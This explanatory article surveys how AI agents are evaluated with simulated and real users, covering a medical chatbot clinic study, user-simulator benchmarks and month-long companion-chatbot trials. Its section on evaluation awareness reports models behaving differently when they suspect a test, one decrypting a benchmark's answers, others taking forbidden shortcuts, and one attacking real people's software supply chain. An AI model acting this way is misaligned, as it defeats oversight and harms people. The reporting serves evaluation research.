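Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

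The 90% figure measures what AMIE suggested, so it isn't comparable with the 34.5% in Bean's study, which measures what participants concluded. The nearest equivalent in that study is the 68.6% of conversations in which the models mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE's higher score is probably due partly to a newer model and to the way it leads the interview, but the cases and scoring also differed.

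AMIE may also have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgment of clinicians, who had often been sent AMIE's list. Clinicians returned 44 questionnaires about visits where they had seen AMIE's material in advance, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If the list swayed some diagnoses, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. Its accuracy was slightly higher in the cases without a confirming test, as one would expect if this happened, but the difference wasn't significant, and conditions that need no test may be easier to recognise.

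The patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although most would be happy to use it again. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of simulated consultations. This seems likely for confidentiality at least, since actors don't share their own medical information. Physicians who read the clinic transcripts, however, rated the conversations higher than physicians had in the earlier actor study, which used an older model.

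### What the clinic study couldn't show

A physician watched every chat through a video call and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the patient became distressed or if the patient asked to end it. None of the 100 completed chats had to be stopped. This is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out an uncommon problem. The highest underlying rate $p$ that would still produce no stops 5% of the time is given by:

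$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03$$

The result is therefore compatible with a stop in about 3% of chats. If AMIE had handled all 1,452 urgent visits, that rate would have meant about 43 stops.

According to the preprint, supervisors spoke up three times without stopping the chat. One checked for signs of an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News, however, reports in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Either way, the study tested AMIE together with a physician who could fix its mistakes.

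The supervising physician also talked to each patient after the chat, correcting any errors and answering questions, before the patient rated AMIE. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the session, but the physician may have contributed to that improvement. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients who knew someone was watching may have given inflated ratings, and were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online.

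Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AMIE made appointments shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients healthier. Clinicians called the material helpful in 33 of the 44 questionnaires, but they might have said the same about a nurse's notes or a paper form.

It did compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Evaluators who weren't told which was which found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. In the three-visit study with actors, physicians hadn't been rated higher than AMIE on any measure. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, consult the medical records and read AMIE's transcript. The blinding was also imperfect.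 Evaluators guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the agent's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the study's results combine both versions of the agent.

### A trial with a comparison group

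A trial of a different agent, PreA, at two centres in China included a comparison group. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI systems that question patients before a consultation, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people and analysed 2,069. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients and their companions rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without.

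Because the assignment was random, PreA probably caused these differences. It saved specialists time, but patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot first, so their total time rose from about 4.4 minutes to 6.6. The specialists also judged PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so an ordinary questionnaire might have done as well as PreA.

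Studies of medical agents in everyday use are still rare. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* includes a literature search up to August 2026, which found that reviews consistently call the lack of evaluation after deployment a critical gap.

AMIE's developers have returned to actors to test a newer version. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* compares AMIE by text, AMIE by video and physicians by video in 100 scenarios. The Boston results come from a text-only agent, so they are weak evidence about how the video version would do with real patients.

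The AMIE studies do not isolate the effect of acting, because the agent, the cases and the setting all changed between the actor trials and the clinic. Researchers could measure that effect more directly by turning the clinic's cases into briefings and having actors play those patients with the same version of AMIE.

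## When a language model plays the user

Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were a poor guide to which medical cases people would struggle with. More detailed evidence about simulated users comes from customer service, much of it from the benchmark τ-bench.

### How τ-bench runs a conversation

Each τ-bench task consists of an instruction for the customer, a mock database of bookings or orders, and the company policies that the agent must follow. For example, the instruction might describe a customer who wants to move a flight to the next day, will pay up to $50 for the change, and would otherwise keep the original booking. The agent never sees the instruction, so it has to find this out by asking.

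The simulated user writes the opening message. Before replying, the agent can make tool calls, which are commands that search or change the database. For example, it might retrieve the booking and look up the next day's fare before stating the fee. The simulated user then receives its instruction and the conversation so far, without the tool calls or their results, and writes the next message. It ends the conversation by sending a stop signal. The automatic database check then scores the agent 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

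If company policy forbids the change, the database should stay the same, so an agent that explained the rule clearly and an agent that did nothing would both score 1. The simulator can also cause a wrong score. If it accepts a $90 fee despite the $50 limit, the agent scores 0 for doing what the customer asked.

### Scoring a simulator against people

Zhou and colleagues kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the tasks and the database check the same, and changed only who played the customer. They tried 31 language models in the role, including four trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The 451 human players formed three separate groups, and each group covered all 165 tasks once. Even two groups of people differ somewhat, so comparing the groups shows how closely one can reasonably expect a simulator to match human players.

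The researchers compared the customers' messages on four dimensions. Communication style includes politeness and the length of messages. Information pattern is how much the customer reveals in each turn. Clarification covers expressions of doubt and certainty, and error reaction covers emotional language, accusations and changes of approach. A program counted these features using word lists and text patterns. For each feature $m$, the researchers compared the simulator's value $M_m$ with the human value $H_m$ using the Dice score:

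$$\text{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. The score for a dimension is the average over its features.

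The Dice score compares overall averages, so it can't detect a lack of variety among simulated customers. If 15% of real customers were polite in every message and the rest never were, a simulator that made every customer polite in 15% of their messages would still get a perfect score.

To compare outcomes, Zhou and colleagues used calibration error, a measure they adapted from Seshadri and colleagues. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty according to how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators. At each level $b$, they took the difference between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, ignored its sign, and weighted it by the share of tasks at that level:

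$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks at level $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. The following example uses invented numbers, with 100 tasks and only three levels.

| Level (invented data) | Tasks | Success, simulated user | Success, human players | Difference | Weighted difference |
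|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 4 points |
| Medium | 30 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Easy | 50 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 5 points |

The calibration error is 12 percentage points, or 0.12. The agent's overall success rate is 67.5% with the simulator and 63.5% with people. These differ by only four points because the simulator's success rates are too low on the hard tasks and too high on the others, so the errors partly cancel. Calibration error is always at least as large as the overall difference and can be much larger.

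The players also rated each conversation, and so did the simulators. Zhou and colleagues took the average absolute difference between the two sets of ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracted it from 1 and multiplied by 100 to get a score they call Eval. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six components:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The table gives the results for some of the simulators. The top row compares the groups of people with one another.

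| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
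| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, which is 16.7 points below the human groups. Style accounts for about seven of those points, ratings for nearly four, and calibration error for less than one. The index therefore mostly measures whether a simulator writes and rates like a person. A developer who only wants to know how often the agent will succeed should look at calibration error separately.

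GPT-4o illustrates the difference. It had one of the worst style scores, but its calibration error of 0.096 was close to the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors much more like a person and had a far larger calibration error. A simulator can evidently get the success rate about right while sounding nothing like a customer. (The estimates vary by about 0.02 between groups, so small differences in calibration error mean little.)

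GPT-5.1 rated the experience of talking to the agent more favorably than people did, but was a little less likely to rate the task as successful. It scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale only two points wide, and was much more likely to answer that it would use the agent again. A developer who used such ratings to predict whether customers would like an agent would probably be too optimistic.

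### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with human players. Zhou and colleagues call these simulators an "easy mode" and give several reasons.

Simulated users tend to reveal too much at once. A typical one might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of the order, whereas a person would give a first name and ask for help with a return. The agent then never has to ask for missing details, work out which of two customers called Sarah it is talking to, or help someone who can't remember which email address they used.

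Simulated users stay polite and rarely argue when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent says it can't find an order, a person may insist that the order exists or complain that the service is ridiculous. A simulated user is more likely to offer a different piece of information. When GPT-4o played the user, it changed its approach in this way in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These changes help the agent recover from mistakes it would otherwise have had to notice and correct by itself.

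The evidence on error reactions is indirect, because the program counted complaints and changes of approach across whole conversations, not just after the agent made a mistake. Simulators may complain less partly because the agent gives them less to complain about.

Simulators also don't all err in the same direction. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instruction was clear. UserLM-8B expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its messages and used words of certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. The agent also succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8B, than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A low success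 rate in simulation can therefore mean that the simulator plays the user badly, so a simulator that is harder for the agent isn't necessarily more realistic.

### The human players had no orders to return either

Zhou and colleagues measured how much simulators differ from crowd workers playing a role. The difference between simulators and real customers could be larger or smaller, and it probably varies by behaviour.

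The gap is probably larger in how much information users give. People included an average of 2.6 identifiers, such as names and order numbers, in each message, but they could copy these from the screen. The gap is probably larger for anger too, because a crowd worker who demands that the airline waive a fee won't have to pay it.

The scores might understate how closely simulators match real customers in message length. Crowd workers have a reason to type as little as possible, whereas someone who has lost money may write a long and careful explanation. Long messages would then count against the simulator in the index even though real customers write them too.

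The human score of 92.7 shows only that different groups of American crowd workers play these customers in similar ways.

### Comparing simulators with people who had real requests

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with users who had chosen their own tasks. They took samples of 5,000 conversations about coding and about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and a simulator then pursued the same goal in a new conversation with a different assistant.

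Another model described how each user had behaved, including how they made requests, responded to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. The researchers converted these descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters, each representing a type of behaviour. They could then compare $P(c)$, the share of real users in cluster $c$, with $Q(c)$, the share of simulated users:

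$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This quantity is large when simulators rarely behave in ways that are common among real users. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ measures the opposite fault, where simulators behave in ways that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both faults into one number, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Unlike the Dice scores, this method can detect a simulator that makes every user behave like the average user.

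| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |

All 24 simulators differed from the real users much more than a second sample of real users did. Most simulators also behaved alike, so trying several of them is a weaker check than it appears. The simulators came fairly close to people in what they asked for and the background they gave, but differed more in style and in the kinds of conversational moves they made. This broadly agrees with Zhou's results, where most simulators did worst on style.

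Mehri and colleagues tested whether the clusters were meaningful by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

However, some of the measured gap may come from the set-up. The WildChat users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, while the simulators talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5. Someone who gets a bad answer from GPT-3.5 complains or rephrases, but a simulator that gets a good answer has no reason to. Comparing two samples of real users doesn't reveal this effect, because both samples used the older models. The simulator also started with a summary of the goal drawn from the whole conversation, including anything the real user worked out only during it.

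### Why a better model need not be a better simulator

Developers train language models to give complete, clear and courteous answers, but users often write messages that are none of these. Training a model to be a better assistant may therefore make it worse at playing a user. Mehri and colleagues found limited evidence of this in a small experiment on writing tasks. A Qwen model behaved more like real users before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, than it did afterward.

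In Zhou's study, models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gives the better answer, did not reliably score higher on the User-Sim Index, except among OpenAI's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and fairly small model, scored higher than GPT-5. In the WildChat comparison, the smaller Llama model was closer to real users than the one with nearly nine times as many parameters.

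More capable models probably still make better simulators. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most capable models that Mehri and colleagues tested, and of the general-purpose models, they came closest to real users. A simulator has to keep track of its goal, stay within its constraints and stop at the right time, and weak models do these things badly. Replacing an old simulator with a new model won't necessarily make the test more realistic, but the newest models are a reasonable place to start.

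The two studies also got different results for the specialised simulators. HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9 on Zhou's index, far below the general-purpose models, yet it matched the best models on coding in the WildChat comparison. The tasks probably explain much of this, since a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed instruction, while the WildChat simulators only had to pursue a general goal. The human standard also differed, because one study used role players and the other used people with requests of their own. Whatever the cause, a simulator's score on one kind of conversation is a poor predictor of how realistic it will be on another.

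### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the values measured for real users, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work. Still, the result suggests that making a simulator ruder or vaguer won't automatically bring the agent's success rate closer to its rate with real users.

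Mehri and colleagues had more success by combining simulators. When they pooled conversations from two models that behaved differently, the mixture was closer to the behaviour of real WildChat users than either model was alone. They did not test whether an agent would succeed as often with the mixture as with people, which someone running τ-bench would need to know.

A more ambitious approach is to train the simulator on recorded conversations. UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat, and of all the simulators it came closest to the WildChat writers. Mehri and colleagues advise caution about this result because the training data overlapped with the test data. UserLM-8B did poorly on τ-bench, where it included nearly twice as many identifiers in each message as people did. Training on requests for help with essays and code evidently didn't prepare it to play an airline customer. *Beyond Cooperative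 Simulators* used customer-service conversations, but they were the ones recorded with Zhou's role players.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real users' messages instead of imitating users. They took ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed the company to use, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates.

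This check is more demanding than the others because it compares predictions with what the model did in actual use. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right for 7 of the 13. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

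The method did less well against the very simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better overall. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live service, which engineers can probably fix.

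Replaying conversations can't replace τ-bench, because the user never reacts to the new reply. It can estimate how often an agent will say something false to a customer, but it can't show whether the customer notices, objects and eventually gets the refund. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues continued the conversations for several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they were counting misbehaviour in replies, not completed tasks.

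Replaying real conversations also requires access to records of them. Outside researchers can use WildChat, but the typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.44 when they did, instead of 1.75. A simulated test is most useful before a company launches its agent, but at that point the company has no conversations to replay.

For developers who still need whole conversations, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the simulated result is more credible. The people could be real customers, although that would require a live service.

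### Agents that recognise a test

The agent may also behave differently because the conversation is staged. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A simulated customer could make the test easier to recognise, since a polite opening message containing every necessary detail is a clue.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each finished conversation as a test or ordinary use. They also had a monitor search the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the conversations for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

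| GPT-5.2 conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on a task's scoring | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The model could identify almost every conventional test when asked, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. It mentioned being in an alignment test much less often. The ability to spot a test is therefore a poor measure of how often a model thinks about one while working. Mentions are also a poor measure of recognition, since a model might recognise a test without writing about it. Many of the ordinary conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying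 out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

More recent models appear to think about being tested much more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), warns that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

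The 96% is not comparable with the 26.80% for GPT-5.2, because the tests and the ways of counting differed. A model may also consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one. These were tests of safety or technical skill, so none of the figures measures how often an agent recognises an invented customer who wants to change a flight.

### Whether recognition changes what the agent does

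Agents sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). But an agent can also recognise a test and carry on as usual, so researchers need to measure changes in behaviour separately from recognition.

One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports doing this with OpenAI agents on long tasks that involved warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct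 and in the other when it was wrong.

They also compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, though one might expect agents to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose, which suggests that they were trying to satisfy a requirement that didn't exist. This is a correlation, but the experiment with stated purposes makes the explanation plausible. An agent in a role-played refund might similarly decide that the test is about strict adherence to policy, and refuse a request that it would grant to a real customer.

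In a small experiment, a newer model showed the more familiar effect of behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

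This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. The author calls the work very tentative. It used a single task and the wording most likely to have an effect. Still, the two versions responded very differently, so a finding about how one version responds to tests may not hold for the next.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is consistent with suspicion having reduced its misbehaviour, although suppressing these features could also have affected the model in other ways.

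*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a related measure that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Testers therefore can't use it to correct a test result.

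A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

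Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought the situation was fake. The same applies to a customer-service agent that invents a refund policy for a simulated customer. The agent may have decided that the customer wasn't real, but it could also mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

An agent's good behaviour is harder to interpret when it has recognised that it is being tested. Replacing the simulator with crowd workers would make the messages look more natural, but the database would still be a mock and the request invented. A developer can get a rough idea of how much recognition matters by running the same tasks with and without certain clues that the session is a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did with their statements of purpose, and checking whether the agent's decisions change. If they don't, recognition is less of a worry for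 that version of the agent, at least for the clues the developer varied.

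## What a short session leaves out

In most of the tests described so far, each person spent less than an hour with the agent. Many deployments last much longer, and people may use a companion app every evening or a workplace assistant every morning. An effect measured in the first session can shrink, grow or reverse within a month.

### What changes after the first session

The best-known change is that novelty wears off. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software experiments at Microsoft, describes novelty as a desire to use new technology that tends to diminish over time. It calls the opposite pattern, in which people use a technology more as they adopt it, "primacy".

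A decline between sessions can have causes other than novelty wearing off. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) describes a robot that tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. Fewer people stood up immediately in the second session than in the first. They may have lost interest in the robot, but they may also have felt less need to be polite to it, since people tend to be more polite to strangers and they had already met the robot.

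Users also learn an agent's habits. In *PAIR* (2026), people used an emotional-support agent for two weeks. They typed 4.3% fewer characters per turn each day, which compounds to a drop of about 43% by the fourteenth day, while their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Some had learned to give the agent only the details it needed, but one participant shared less because the agent kept repeating its advice. Both reasons led to shorter messages, so the researchers needed interviews to tell them apart.

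Longer use gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent makes a serious error in 2% of sessions, and the errors are independent, a single-session test exposes one user in 50 to an error, but after 20 sessions about a third of users will have seen one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). A single-session test can't show how much trust these users lose or whether they regain it, because the test ends before they have to decide whether to come back.

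Over several weeks, some people come to rely on an agent and others abandon it, and groups change too. Unlike strangers in a single discussion, people who will meet again next week have reasons to keep the peace or to pursue an old grievance. An AI facilitator that gets a quiet member to speak up may also affect who speaks at the next meeting. There seems to be little evidence about AI facilitators in groups that meet repeatedly.

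### How an effect can shrink, grow or reverse

A simple formula can describe an effect that moves steadily from an initial value to a long-run one:

$$E(t) = L + (E_0 - L)\times 2^{-t/h}$$

$E(t)$ is the difference between the agent and the usual service after $t$ days, $E_0$ is the difference in the first twenty-minute session, and $L$ is the level at which the difference settles. The half-life $h$ is the time the difference takes to move halfway from its current value to $L$. The table uses invented numbers and a half-life of seven days, so after 28 days one-sixteenth of the initial distance to $L$ remains.

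| Invented case | First session | Eventual level | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | +12 | +2 | +2.6 |
| Users learn the agent's habits | +2 | +10 | +9.5 |
| Early appeal turns to annoyance | +8 | −4 | −3.3 |

In the third case, the effect becomes negative around day 11. It averages only +0.06 over the 28 days, so a month-long trial that reported just the average would suggest that the agent made no difference.

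The formula has three unknowns, so researchers need measurements from at least three points in time to estimate them. It also assumes that everything changes at the same speed. If novelty fades in a week but users take a month to learn the agent's habits, the effect could fall and then rise.

A short test can overstate one effect of an agent and understate another. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day experiment on a live platform, in which some users got an agent with a more relational persona. In the first six days, the persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% and the total time spent by 9.3%. In the last six days, it increased sessions by 30.4% and total time by 2.6%. The growth in the effect on sessions was only weakly significant, but a six-day test would probably have missed the persona's main effect, bringing people back more often.

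*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that users of a chatbot personalised with their survey answers were less inclined to take its advice in the first session than users of an ordinary version. The gap narrowed over later sessions, so a one-session test would have overstated the disadvantage of personalisation.

### A month with a friendly AI

PRISM-X left open whether people still want an AI that seeks a relationship with them after using it for a while. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, made by adjusting the model's internal activity to be more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user, while the others were more formal.

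The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version of the AI and to either personal topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the formal versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people finding the formal versions more engaging over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis in which participants had seven five-minute chats with a chatbot over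 three weeks and also felt less socially attracted to it as time went on.

In Kirk's trial, the effect of topic on engagement seems to have reversed over time. Personal conversations began 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but the difference shrank by 0.22 points per session. On that trend, it would reach zero around the thirteenth session, and political conversations would be 1.6 points more engaging by the twentieth. Averaged over the month, personal conversations were 0.55 points more engaging, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

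Participants' attachment grew even as the friendly versions appealed to them less. Their sadness about finishing each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and rose faster with the friendly versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People who discussed personal topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

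After a month of daily use, users of the friendly versions were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant. Repeated use may explain the larger difference among daily users, but so may timing, because they answered straight after their last conversation and the others answered after a month without the AI.

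The friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over the month. Asking only about mood at the end of one session would have given misleadingly positive results.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The final analysis covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages.

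Loneliness and socialising with other people each fell by about 0.02 points per week, on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5 respectively. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. The short-run evidence looks more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured loneliness immediately before and after 15-minute chats and found that it fell. Both results could be right, since someone may feel less lonely after a pleasant chat and be about as lonely as ever a month later.

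Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how much time to spend, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the problems. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. The researchers first measured dependence after a week, so the trial also has no figure for it from the first session.

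The researchers randomised people between voice and text, but the result depends on the statistical model. In the main regression, voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. However, its standard errors are about the size one would expect from 4,905 separate people, and the study had only 981 people, with up to five weekly records each. In the model that accounts for repeated records from the same person, neither of the two voices differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes. The links between time spent with the chatbot and worse outcomes were significant in both models.

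Averages can also hide a few users who change a lot. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode on the live service. How emotional their conversations were changed little over time for most users, but clearly rose or fell for a few. A short test with 50 people might include none of these few, and couldn't detect the change if it did.

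### What remains of a single conversation

The trials above measured continued use. Persuasion researchers more often ask how long the effect of one conversation lasts. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions only right after the conversation.

The most encouraging follow-up comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to that person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. (The published abstract gives 2,190 participants. The study's data page, which gained correction files in September 2026, gives 2,044 in the primary analyses.)

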